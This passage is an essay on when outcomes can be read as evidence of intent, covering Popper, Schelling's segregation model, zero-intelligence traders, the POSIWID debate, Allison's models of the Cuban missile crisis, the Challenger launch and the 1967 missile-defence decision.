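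Karl Popper thought that inventing planners was by far the more common mistake. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that explaining a social event, such as a war or a slump, means finding the people who wanted and planned it. He regarded this view as a leftover from religion. Its modern believers blame bankers or capitalists, much as Homer's Greeks blamed the gods for what happened at Troy. He later gave the example of a man who wants to buy a house in a particular district. The man certainly doesn't want to raise prices there, but his appearance as a buyer tends to raise them. Popper thought that the main job of social science was to trace such unintended effects.

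Real conspiracies do occur. The philosopher Charles Pigden (1995) argued in *Popper Revisited* that hardly anyone believes that conspiracies explain everything, so refuting that belief shows nothing about any particular conspiracy. In the Cuban crisis, for example, Cuba and the Soviet Union correctly claimed that the American government was plotting against Fidel Castro. Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* describes the declassified files of Operation Mongoose, a covert American campaign. One paper from July 1962 listed staging a provocation and then overthrowing Castro by force as a serious option. Officials could also keep secrets for a long time. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet ones in Cuba. The administration denied any deal, and the editor of his memoir cut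 an explicit reference to it. The editor admitted this only in 1989.

Popper conceded that conspiracies happen, but claimed that conspirators rarely get what they planned. Operation Mongoose fits that claim rather well. It left Castro in power, and Blanton argues that American threats helped bring about the Soviet missile deployment. So Popper was right to distrust inferring a plotter from a result, but his argument gives no reason to dismiss a documented plot.

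### Neighbourhoods without a planner

Building a pattern from parts that clearly have no plan helps show that it needs no planner. The economist Thomas Schelling did this in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He imagined two kinds of household, each content to live in a mixed area as long as enough of its neighbours were of its own kind. Any household with too few such neighbours moved.

Suppose eight households of two kinds, A and B, live in a row, and each wants at least half of its next-door neighbours to be like itself. Starting from the left, the first discontented household moves to the nearest gap where it would be content, and the others shift along to make room.

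| Step | Street |
|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A B A B |
| After 1 move | B A A B A B A B |
| After 2 moves | A A B B A B A B |
| After 3 moves | A A B B B A A B |
| After 4 moves | A A B B B B A A |

Everyone is now content, so nobody moves again. Each household wanted at least 50% of its neighbours to be of its own kind, and the average is now 75%. The less separated arrangement A A B B A A B B would also have satisfied everyone, with an average of 62.5%, but no household was considering the street as a whole.

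The effect is more striking on a large grid, where each household has up to eight neighbours. In a version that comes with NetLogo, a program for teaching simulation, households that want at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them typically end up with about 70%.

This does not show that real segregation came about this way. American cities also had restrictive covenants and lending rules, written by people who wanted to keep black and white residents apart. Schelling showed that a historian cannot infer from a map of a divided city alone how strongly anyone wanted the division, and so has to look at the covenants as well.

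### Traders who choose at random

Schelling's households had modest goals. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced people in a market with programs that had no goals or memory.

Each program bought or sold units of an imaginary good. A buyer had a value for each unit and a seller had a cost. The programs picked their bids and offers at random, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an offer. In one version, a budget rule also stopped buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from offering below their cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the largest total profit they could have made.

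Across five markets, the random traders with the budget rule averaged about 99% efficiency, human traders about 98%, and random traders without the rule about 78%.

A market with four traders shows why random bidding can do so well. Suppose two buyers value a unit at 100 and 60, and two sellers have costs of 40 and 80. The best outcome is a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller, for a total profit of 60. If all four trade, the total is only (100 + 60) − (40 + 80) = 40, an efficiency of 67%. Without the budget rule, random trading ends at this lower efficiency because everyone eventually trades.

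Now add the rule. Buyers bid anything from zero up to their value, and sellers ask anything from their cost up to 200. A computer keeps picking a random buyer and a random seller until no more trades are possible. The chance that a given pair will agree at one meeting is:

- 11.25% for the buyer at 100 and the seller at 40
- about 1.7% for the buyer at 100 and the seller at 80
- about 2.1% for the buyer at 60 and the seller at 40
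- zero for the buyer at 60 and the seller at 80

The best pair therefore trades first in 11.25 / 15 = 75% of cases, and the remaining two can't trade at all. In the other 25%, all four trade. The average total is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55, or 92% of the maximum. The traders with the most to gain can agree on the widest range of prices, so they tend to trade with each other without intending to.

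The order came from the budget rule and the rules of the auction, which Gode and Sunder had chosen, so the purpose behind it was theirs rather than the traders'. An observer who saw only the efficiency figures might still credit the traders with skill. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten's *Zero Not Enough* (1997) limited the result by showing that random traders do not reliably reach the theoretical market price when supply and demand have a different shape. Some features of real markets may therefore need clever traders, even though high efficiency does not.

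### Survivors

Nozick divided invisible-hand processes into two types. In one, the parts adjust to each other, as Schelling's households do. In the other, a filter removes whatever doesn't fit, and observers see only what is left.

The economist Armen Alchian (1950) gave an example of a filter in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. After a while, everyone still driving is on that road. Someone who met them there might think they had studied a map. Alchian thought firms could be like this. Some set their prices well through calculation and others through imitation or luck, but those that lose money close, and the survivors look as if they had worked out how to make a profit.

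Living things also inherit traits, so small advantages can build up over generations. Suppose that 1% of the moths in a wood with sooty bark are dark, that dark moths leave twice as many surviving young as pale ones, and that the young resemble their parents. The ratio of dark to pale moths starts at 1 to 99 and doubles with every generation. After ten generations it is 1,024 to 99, so 91% of the moths are dark and match the bark, although no moth changed colour or preferred one colour to another.

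Selection complicates the test of whether behaviour adapts when conditions change. If the bark becomes pale again, the moth population will in time become pale too, much as if it were pursuing camouflage as a goal. The difference is that the individual moths don't change colour. Selection also takes time and requires failures, so it cannot explain an industry changing its prices the day after a new tax without any firm closing.

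Survival does not prove that something is well designed. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its existing rivals, and a protected monopoly can last for decades while doing most things badly.

### Whether the purpose of a system is what it does

If a pattern can persist without a planner, we might ignore intentions altogether and define a system's purpose by its results. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, did this in his often-repeated phrase "the purpose of a system is what it does". In a speech that Nelhage (2025) quotes, Beer called this a "bald fact" and a better place to start than assumptions about good intentions.

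Beer was partly joking when he said that the purpose of a system is what it does. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he noted that his home in Wales was 40 miles from a main-line station, and concluded that the purpose of the railway was to discourage him from travelling by train. He admitted that this might be absurd, but his lesson was that it is the observer who attributes a purpose to a system. Others use the dictum more literally. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce.

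The blogger Scott Alexander objected to the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" in his 2025 post *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. By that rule, he wrote, a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients, and New York runs its buses to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital is trying to cure everyone and finding it difficult, and the emissions are a side effect. He complained that people mostly use the slogan to claim that someone intended the worst thing a system does.

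Many readers replied that Alexander had missed the point of the dictum "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID), though they disagreed about what the point was. He answered them at length in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. The most popular reading was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering, but thought the dictum presents one possibility as the only one. Another reader defended the dictum as a consultant's tool for stopping managers from protecting a failing procedure by repeating what it is for.

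Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander*, offered the most careful defence. He argued that goals belong to individuals and depend on what is in their minds, while a system's purpose is the role it reliably plays. Nobody designed a bird's wings, but people still say they are for flying. Reddy accepted that the dictum works badly for hospitals and armies, whose results depend on how hard their task is. It works better where a system's own incentives produce the result. A civil service that rewards caution will block rapid change, whatever its leaders hope for.

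Reddy and Alexander disagree partly about what the word "purpose" means. Reddy's sense doesn't require anyone to hold a goal, so an explanation that cites a purpose in this sense is still mechanical. Alexander could accept everything Reddy says about the civil service and call it an effect of bad incentives. It becomes a problem when someone establishes a purpose in Reddy's sense and then blames people as if they held it as a goal, which is what Alexander means by the word.

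Alexander's better argument is about prediction. If a hospital heard of a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, it would eventually adopt it. If its cure rate were about to rise from 66% to 70%, it would not try to bring the rate back down. The goal of curing patients and the goal of a 66% cure rate both fit the record so far, but only the first predicts this behaviour. The same approach can detect a hidden purpose. When an organisation keeps refusing cheap remedies for a failure it knows about, it becomes less believable that it is trying to fix the failure and finding it hard.

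A reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested a similar test, asking whether the system would happily switch if it could produce the good result without the bad one. Alexander liked this but saw a difficulty. Suppose that a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive. The board, the donors and the junior staff would make the change, but the chief executive would not, and the charity's current behaviour is a compromise among them. We can still give a good answer about what each of them wants, but not about what the charity wants.

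## Organisational routines

A charity's staff can answer letters, approve grants and file accounts much as they did last month without deciding what the charity's goals are. Governments also run largely on procedure, and an observer who treats everything a government does as a choice will sometimes attribute its actions to decisions that nobody made.

Allison built his second model of government, which he called organisational process, on this idea. No leader can follow diplomacy, defence, finance and intelligence at once, so a government divides its problems among departments and gives each authority over its own part. Departments with narrow responsibilities develop narrow concerns. They promote people devoted to their work, hear mostly from outsiders with a stake in it, and measure their health by their budget and staff. Allison uses this to explain why Kennedy's first defence budget caused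 an outburst from the Air Force. The budget gave the service about 4% more money but cut its share of military spending, which mattered more inside the service.

Large organisations also need procedures, because hundreds of people can't act together by each doing what seems best. Allison compares such an organisation to an American football team, whose players run rehearsed plays and whose quarterback only chooses which one. He calls a rehearsed set of procedures a programme, and the set of programmes available to an organisation its repertoire, which is always short. When something triggers a programme, people carry it out much as they rehearsed it, whether or not it suits the occasion. For example, American tactical air crews trained to fight enemy aircraft, and kept doing so when the war in Vietnam mostly required support for ground troops.

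Leaders can choose between programmes, and occasionally stop or alter one. Allison writes that they can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what large organisations do. Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing anything in the navy was like punching a feather bed until he was exhausted, then finding it just as it was before.

Most of these ideas came from studies of business and administration. Herbert Simon had argued that people lack the time, information and brainpower to find the best option, so they rely on simple rules that work well enough. Richard Cyert and James March had described firms that deal with conflicting goals one at a time, look for solutions close to where the problem appeared, and arrange their affairs so that they don't have to predict the future. Allison applied these ideas to governments, but admitted that hardly anyone had studied government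 organisations closely enough to fill in the details.

Under this model, Allison infers that if a nation does something today, its organisations were doing something only slightly different yesterday, or already had a procedure for it. This inference replaces reasoning back from the act to a goal.

Allison illustrates the difference with Pearl Harbor, drawing on a study by Roberta Wohlstetter. By 7 December 1941 Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the American fleet there, had received a war warning and several reports that Japanese officials were destroying codes and papers. An observer who assumes a competent unitary actor would expect the fleet to be at sea and patrol planes to be in the air. Neither was the case, so that observer has to suspect either mass incompetence or a plot to let the attack happen. Allison's explanation is that the navy was following its routine, doing almost exactly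 what it had done on the previous two days.

### The timing of a discovery

On 22 October 1962, two weeks before congressional elections, Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Allison attributed the timing to the procedures of the intelligence services, though a suspicious observer might have thought someone had picked the date.

Those services had to sort through a great many worthless reports. The CIA's file of reports about missiles in Cuba was five inches thick for 1959 alone, before the Soviet Union had sent any arms there. On 12 September 1962 an agent in Cuba did see the rear end of a strategic missile. Agents' reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and this one arrived on the 21st. Two days earlier, the heads of intelligence had concluded that Moscow would not put offensive missiles in Cuba.

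Spy planes might have settled the matter sooner, but officials kept them away from western Cuba, where Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were nearly ready to fire. China had shot down an American U-2 on loan to Taiwan on 9 September, and officials feared that losing another would force them to give up the flights. Then an intelligence officer, Colonel Wright, noticed that the anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba stood in the same trapezoid pattern that protected strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. On 4 October officials approved a flight over the area.

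The successful flight did not take place for another ten days, until 14 October. The State Department pressed for a less risky option, such as drones, while the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. In the end, Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's planes.

Allison makes a good case that nobody needed to choose the date of the discovery, but calling all of it routine goes too far. Officials had a clear reason for avoiding western Cuba, and the Air Force and the CIA both knew what they were fighting over. Many of those involved acted with a purpose, but the American government as a whole had no purpose that a discovery in mid-October served.

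### The missile sites

The Soviets had shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but their crews then built the launch sites in plain view, using their usual layout. An observer looking for a purpose might suppose that Moscow wanted the Americans to find the missiles, or at least didn't mind. In *Essence of Decision*, the 1971 book that grew out of his paper, Allison suggested instead that the crews were building as they always had in the Soviet Union, where they had no need to hide the sites. Bendor and Hammond found this an interesting alternative, but noted that the Soviets may also have had sound engineering reasons for the layout.

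In May 2022 the Russian defence ministry declassified documents that allow a partial check. Radchenko and Zubok (2023), in *Blundering on the brink*, describe how Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the Soviet missile forces, visited Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert. He was an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, and he told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide them. In July Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, inspected the proposed sites from a helicopter. The palms stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered one-sixteenth of the ground. Statsenko and the officers with him reported the problem to their superiors at once, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev, who went ahead believing the missiles would stay secret until they were in place.

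This is strong evidence of a blunder. Khrushchev acted deliberately and wanted secrecy, but he was wrong about the trees. A purposive explanation of the deployment can easily account for this mistake if it is based on the beliefs Khrushchev actually had, and it need not suppose that he wanted Washington to see the missiles.

The documents also support Allison's view that leaders should expect incomplete and distorted information from the organisations below them, and the lost warning is a good example. (Radchenko and Zubok rightly say "apparently", since a spoken warning might leave no record.) The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, which introduces the same collection, describes equipment unsuited to the tropics. Fuses failed, metal corroded and generators cut out. Officers made recommendations and asked for new equipment throughout the spring and summer, but Moscow did nothing until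 August. One would expect an organisation with a fixed repertoire to send its usual equipment, even to an unusual place.

Allison's picture of the crews is less well supported. Someone measured the gaps between the palms, which would have been unnecessary if the crews had simply been repeating what they did at home. Statsenko's team looked for cover, found almost none and objected. Habit is still a plausible explanation for the standard layout, and for why the crews did so little with nets and paint until after Kennedy's speech, when they began to camouflage the sites in earnest. The explanation therefore combines blunder and routine. A mistaken belief at the top led to the plan, a chain of command failed to correct it, and habit probably shaped what the crews built.

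### The blockade

Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred an air strike to a blockade. They wanted a "surgical" strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. According to Allison, the Air Force drew on existing plans for dealing with Castro and proposed as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and artillery near the American base at Guantanamo. It said that a smaller attack couldn't guarantee success because the missiles were listed as "mobile" in its manuals. In the second week of the crisis, after the blockade was in place, civilian experts found that moving a missile took six days. The "mobile" classification seems to have removed the option that many of Kennedy's advisers liked best, though their moral objections to a surprise attack also influenced the decision.

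Allison's best-known claim about the blockade is that the navy resisted an order from the president. On 23 October the British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. According to published accounts, Kennedy agreed immediately and overruled the navy's protests. But three days later a destroyer stopped the freighter *Marcula*, and Allison worked out from the location that the blockade was still on its original line, 500 miles out. He also noticed that a Soviet tanker, the *Vinnitsa*, had reached Havana although the navy had no record of meeting it. He concluded that the line had probably not moved because the navy resisted, and that Kennedy therefore had to let one or more Soviet ships through.

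Allison's detective work was ingenious but mostly wrong. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, examined declassified naval records and questioned officers who had taken part. The blockade line did stay 500 nautical miles from the eastern tip of Cuba until 30 October, as Allison had thought. But the *Vinnitsa* was already well inside it when the blockade began, so Kennedy had not let the ship through.

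Bouchard also doubts that President Kennedy ever ordered the navy to move the line. Staff at the White House and the Pentagon plotted the ships' positions on charts, so the navy could not have disobeyed without the president noticing. Robert Kennedy describes the order in his memoir, but he wrongly puts the original line at 800 miles. He also writes that his brother had ordered the removal of American missiles from Turkey, when the president had only asked for a study. Bouchard thinks the president probably asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to delay the first boardings, and suggested moving the line as one way to do it. They then agreed to keep the navy's ships where they were, beyond the reach of Cuban aircraft, and to board no ship until it reached the line.

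Bouchard's account of what the two men said relies partly on the recollections of Admiral Anderson, then head of the navy, and other officers, who had a strong motive to deny that the navy had defied a president. The evidence for the position of the line and the date of the *Vinnitsa*'s passage does not depend on their recollections.

Even ships' positions can be misleading evidence of their orders. In a 1978 research note, the political scientist Dan Caldwell used the locations of eleven American ships to establish where the line was. Bouchard objects that only five of the eleven had stations on it. The ships were still on their way from port until about 9 a.m. on 24 October, and afterwards they often left their stations to refuel or follow Soviet vessels. Caldwell's data on the ships' behaviour were accurate enough, but inferring orders from them requires knowing each ship's job.

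Bouchard's research removes one example of routine but also supplies better ones. On 3 October, before anyone had photographed the missiles, the Atlantic Fleet issued a plan for a total blockade of Cuba. The navy used an adapted version of this plan, and the only major change that civilian leaders made to the final version was to let oil products through. This fits Allison's rule of inference very well.

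The rules for opening fire show how a routine can run without a decision by senior leaders. In 1958 the navy adopted the principle that a commander could fire first if an attack was clearly coming, and in 1962 commanders near Florida applied it to Cuban missile boats. To stop them, Kennedy would have had to forbid this specifically. Bouchard could not establish whether anyone raised the matter with him.

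When Kennedy did know about a programme, he could stop it. He had ruled that only he, or McNamara in his absence, could decide to retaliate if Cuban defences attacked an American plane. On 27 October, the day a U-2 strayed over Siberia, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. This met the agreed conditions for retaliation, but Kennedy held off. Allison therefore seems too pessimistic about what leaders can do when they are watching a matter closely, but about right on the many matters they are not watching closely.

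### Whether the rival had a fair chance

Testing whether routine explains behaviour better than purpose does requires a good purposive explanation. Bendor and Hammond complain that Allison's is not good enough. His rational actor seems to want one thing, chooses once, faces no uncertainty and hardly considers how an opponent will respond, but rational actors needn't be like that. The Soviet Union, for example, could have wanted both to improve the nuclear balance and to protect Cuba. Protecting Cuba may have played a part in the decision to place missiles there even if, as Allison argued, other measures would have protected it better.

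Bendor and Hammond use a small game to show what Allison left out. The Americans decide how closely to inspect Cuba, and the Soviets decide whether to install missiles. In each cell of the table, a higher number means a better result for the side it belongs to.

| | Soviets install missiles | Soviets hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Americans inspect closely** | US 1, USSR −1 | US −1, USSR 1 |
| **Americans inspect casually** | US −1, USSR 1 | US 2, USSR 0 |

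If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets do better not to install missiles. Close inspection is then wasted effort, so the Americans relax. That makes it worth installing missiles, which makes it worth inspecting closely again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side has to be unpredictable. If the Soviets install missiles with probability p, close inspection is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the Americans, and casual inspection is worth −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p. The two are equal when p = 0.6. The same calculation for the Soviets shows that the Americans should inspect closely one-third of the time.

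An outsider watching such a policy would see American attention to Cuba come and go for no apparent reason, and could easily blame bureaucratic muddle. Yet both sides would be acting quite rationally. This doesn't mean that the gaps in the real U-2 flights were a clever strategy, since Allison documents where they came from. It does mean that irregular behaviour is weak evidence against a plan. (Bendor and Hammond concede that when Allison wrote, game theory was poorly equipped to deal with one side's doubts about what the other wanted.)

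They also dispute the assumption that simple rules produce simple, predictable behaviour. One of their examples repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 3.7 × x × (1 − x). Starting from 0.4, this gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and 0.293, and it never settles down. Anyone who saw only the numbers would probably think they were random. Chess, which Allison had used to illustrate his models, has just six kinds of piece but more possible games than anyone could ever play.

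Bendor and Hammond also describe an official who has two remedies for a recurring problem, and who becomes more likely to reuse a remedy after it works and less likely after it fails. If one remedy works 80% of the time and the other 60%, their formula implies that the official will in the long run use the better one (1 − 0.6) / [(1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.6)] = two-thirds of the time, and will never stop switching between them. An official who knew the odds and wanted the best results would choose the better remedy every time, and so would look less flexible than the one following the rule.

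Monotonous behaviour is an unreliable sign of a routine. Bendor and Hammond suggest a more demanding test, whether an observer could have predicted which rule would apply. The American tax code and the law courts have so many rules that someone can nearly always find one, after the event, to fit what happened. Allison accused others of fitting goals to behaviour in this way, and an analyst who does it with rules makes the same mistake.

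Allison also compares routines with a perfectly rational actor, which makes them look worse than a comparison with a real person would. Simon had praised routines because habit frees people to think about what is new. Organisations can also be more reliable than their members. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it had several teams work separately on the same essential component. If each of four teams has an even chance of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Kennedy could hardly have found the missiles in Cuba or run a blockade without routines.

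Other critics focus on Allison's third model, in which policy comes out of bargaining among officials. Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, cites a 1992 reassessment by the political scientist David Welch in support of two criticisms. The first is that Allison lets so many things influence an official's position that nobody can predict when the interests of the official's own organisation will decide it. The second is that the missile crisis was a poor case to choose, since Kennedy made the important decisions himself. The first criticism applies equally to an analyst with a long list of routines. The second is less serious for explanations based on routines, because a president who decides alone still has to choose from what the Air Force and the navy say they can do.

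Allison published a revised edition of his book with Philip Zelikow in 1999. Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought the new edition still failed to explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

### The Challenger launch

The missile crisis lasted less than two weeks, which gives an observer little chance to watch a routine develop. Problems with the space shuttle's booster rockets lasted for years, and NASA kept records throughout.

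On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the boosters had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, Thiokol's managers talked privately, and the company withdrew its objection. Many people concluded that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had knowingly taken the risk.

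The sociologist Diane Vaughan also expected to study a case of misconduct. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules. For example, NASA had repeatedly issued waivers that allowed the shuttle to fly despite the problem with the joint. Vaughan found that a waiver was a required procedure with its own reviews and paperwork, although to outsiders the waivers looked like a way of dodging safety requirements.

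Vaughan traced the problem back to the second shuttle flight, in 1981, when hot gas eroded one of the rings, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Engineers studied the damage, decided that the joint still had a safety margin, and formally accepted the risk. When later flights brought more damage, they went through the same steps, and each time the damage they had already accepted made the new damage look less alarming. She called this the normalisation of deviance. It resembles Allison's rule of inference, except that here a standard of acceptable damage carried over from one flight to the next and gradually became looser.

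Her account also helps explain why the engineers' warning failed. NASA expected engineers to support objections with figures, and theirs were weak. The worst leak of hot gas had happened on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, but gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage, which nobody had done that evening. It found that the joints had been damaged on all four of the coolest flights, but on only three of the roughly twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coolest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is less than 1 in 200. The managers had not seen this comparison, which suggests that they did not knowingly gamble on the launch.

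In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's explanation replaced power with culture. The engineers who argued against the launch that night had plainly not come to accept the danger, and their superiors overruled them after hearing their objections. During the private discussion, one Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The commission concluded that the company had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

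Vaughan's explanation seems the better one for the years before the launch, when both engineers and managers kept approving flights with a joint that did not work as designed. Treating that as one long gamble would be strange, since losing a shuttle was bound to harm NASA far more than any delay. The evening before the launch is harder to explain without the managers' own goals, because four of them made the final decision at Thiokol without giving the engineers a vote.

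## Semi-independent bodies and bargaining inside a group

The four managers at Thiokol eventually agreed, but the people at the top of a government often have to act while they still disagree. Allison's third model, which he called bureaucratic politics, is about how they do this.

The actors in this model are people in jobs, whom Allison calls players. They include the president, the heads of departments and armed services, their staffs, and sometimes senators or journalists. Each has an idea of the national interest, but also an organisation to protect, favourite programmes and a career. Their power depends on their authority and backing, on how well they use these, and on how powerful other people think they are. Losing a fight damages a player's reputation, so players prefer fights they expect to win. They are busy, and mostly deal with whichever decision is due that day.

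A player's job shapes their opinions, or in the slogan Allison uses, "where you stand depends on where you sit". When Congress investigated the B-36 bomber in 1949, an admiral, as expected, called it a bad gamble with national security, and the civilian head of the Air Force, also as expected, praised what it could do.

Sometimes one group wins. Allison thinks policy is more often a "resultant", a term he takes from physics. If one tug pulls a ship north and another pulls it equally hard to the east, the ship moves north-east, although neither captain wants to go there. Someone on shore who assumed there was only one captain would look for something attractive in the north-east. Other parts of a policy come from confusion, as when a question comes up too late for anyone to settle it.

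Allison explains the blockade of Cuba partly in this way. The advisers Kennedy trusted most had united behind it, and Allison argues that who supported the rival plan for an air strike mattered more than how they argued for it. This is hard to check because, as Allison himself says, documents tend to hide bargaining and each participant knows only a small piece of the story.

### A missile defence with several purposes

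In 1967, while Americans were puzzling over the Soviet anti-missile system, their own government announced one that was at least as puzzling. On 18 September, McNamara told newspaper editors in San Francisco that a heavy defence against Soviet missiles would be futile because the Soviets would build enough extra missiles to overwhelm it. He then announced that the United States would build a lighter system aimed at China, and warned his audience to resist pressure to expand it into the heavy one.

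According to Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), McNamara afterwards kept saying that the system was for defence against China, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, and leading senators called it the beginning of a large system against the Soviet Union. President Johnson said nothing. The first construction looked just like the start of a defence of American cities against a large Soviet attack. In January, when he asked Congress for about $375 million in case arms talks failed, Johnson had mentioned yet another purpose, protecting America's own missiles.

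It is hard to say what the United States wanted if we treat it as a single actor. The State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966) make the announcement easier to understand. On 6 December 1966, Johnson met McNamara and the Joint Chiefs in Austin, Texas. The Chiefs wanted to protect 25 cities, at a cost of $10 billion over ten years. McNamara opposed this and expected the two countries to end up spending more than $30 billion each without being any safer. His deputy, Cyrus Vance, added that the cities left out would demand protection too, which would double the American cost.

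Johnson asked, "Is there any middle ground in this debate?" He also asked what Congress would think. McNamara guessed that 40% would want the system, 25% would oppose it and the rest could go either way. Johnson then asked again for a middle alternative. McNamara had already offered one as a fallback, a limited system that could protect American missiles or stop a future Chinese attack, an accidental missile launch or a small Soviet attack meant as blackmail.

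The limited system was nobody's first choice on military grounds. McNamara preferred to build nothing and the Chiefs preferred something much bigger. Defence against China was one of four uses on McNamara's list, and some of his colleagues did not consider it very pressing. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Rostow (1967) told Johnson on 2 August that McNamara had drafted the speech, that the Chinese had always been extremely cautious in military matters, and that there was "no reason for panic". The National Security Archive concludes that Johnson gave in to pressure from Congress and the Chiefs, and that McNamara used China to rationalise the decision. That seems broadly right, although McNamara had been talking about a Chinese threat for at least nine months and probably didn't think it was imaginary.

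Some players had stakes that had little to do with missiles. Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, gives the example of AT&T, the main contractor, which didn't depend much on defence work but whose part in missile defence helped it fend off an antitrust suit that would have broken it up. Halperin was a Pentagon official at the time, so he knew many of the people involved, but he admits to guessing some of their positions.

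The compromise didn't even end the dispute. Spurgeon Keeny, an official, had warned that opponents would see a thin system as a first step toward a larger one, while supporters would call it grossly inadequate. TIME's *The Missing Card* soon reported attacks on Johnson and McNamara from both sides.

### Whether the president was in charge

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected that accounts like this make presidents look weaker than they are. The president appoints most of the important players, can dismiss them, and decides whose advice to hear, so the players are not independent. Robert Kennedy had a say in the missile crisis because his brother wanted him there, since his job as attorney general did not entitle him to one.

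Krasner also doubted that people stand where they sit. In the missile crisis the secretary of defence was among the more peaceful advisers. In 1966 and 1967 he was again urging diplomacy, over Vietnam, while the secretary of state defended the military. (The political scientist Edward Rhodes later tested a version of the slogan on the US Navy, where aviators, submariners and surface sailors compete for money. In a 1994 article he found that knowing which group the navy's chief came from did little to predict how the service spent it.)

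Krasner thought even the ten-day delay before the U-2 flight over western Cuba was only partly bureaucratic. The Air Force and the CIA quarrelled for about five of those days, and he attributed the rest to an engine failure and bad weather.

Krasner worried mainly that if nobody can control the bureaucracy, voters have no reason to punish anyone for what it does. Some of Kennedy's former advisers were already describing Vietnam as a war that no president had wanted. Krasner thought leaders might well prefer to seem "ineffectual rather than evil". Robert Art made a similar case in *Bureaucratic Politics and American Foreign Policy* (1973). He thought presidents had more control than the model allowed, and that senior officials' shared beliefs and domestic politics often explained policy better than the officials' jobs did.

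E-International Relations' *'Almost Perfect'* replies that the danger to democracy doesn't make the model a less accurate description. If governments do work this way, voters need to know. Each player in the bargaining is also still responsible for their own moves.

A better reply is that presidents choose only some of the players. Johnson had inherited McNamara from Kennedy, and he could not dismiss senators. Krasner concedes that when a president isn't paying attention, agencies may start policies that suit themselves and conflict with one another, so that the state looks confused. He calls this a failure by leaders to assert control. He may be right about any single case, but presidents have limited time and can't watch everything, so some agencies will always be acting on their own. These are the semi-independent bodies of Allison's chessboard, and Washington and Berlin had the same trouble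 with their agents in Samoa.

In *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, however, Drezner (2000) studied agencies founded to promote a particular idea and argued that independence involves a trade-off. Agencies that other departments can't interfere with are more likely to survive but less likely to spread their idea. An observer who sees one agency pursuing a clear goal should therefore be slow to assume that the rest of the government shares it.

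Krasner also conceded that presidents struggle to control how others carry out their orders. He probably conceded more than he had to, because his chief example was Allison's story about the navy failing to move the blockade line, and Bouchard's research later undermined that story.

The missile-defence decision partly supports each side. The State Department's historians found that Johnson had vetted McNamara's speech and supported it, so the reporters who guessed that somebody had overruled McNamara at the last minute were wrong. Johnson had asked for a middle course and got one. His wish to avoid a fight with Congress and the Chiefs explains quite well why he approved a limited system. But it does not explain what the system was for, and the American government had no single answer to that question.

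### Problems and solutions that meet by chance

In Allison's model the players know what they want, but *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organisations where people often don't. Cohen, March and Olsen called these "organized anarchies" and used universities as their main example. Goals are vague, nobody fully understands how the organisation gets its results, and the people involved in decisions keep changing.

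In such a place, problems, solutions, participants and occasions when somebody has to choose something come and go more or less separately. A solution can come before its problem, as when someone who has bought a computer system goes looking for a use for it. An occasion for choice is like a rubbish bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have, and the result depends on what is in the bin when someone takes it away.

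Suppose a university department meets to replace a retired chemist. One professor complains about the shortage of laboratories, and a visiting administrator is keen on online teaching. The department decides to hire someone to teach chemistry online. If the meeting had been a week later, the administrator would have been away, and the department might have hired another laboratory chemist. An outsider reading the job advertisement would reasonably infer that the department had a strategy of moving courses online.

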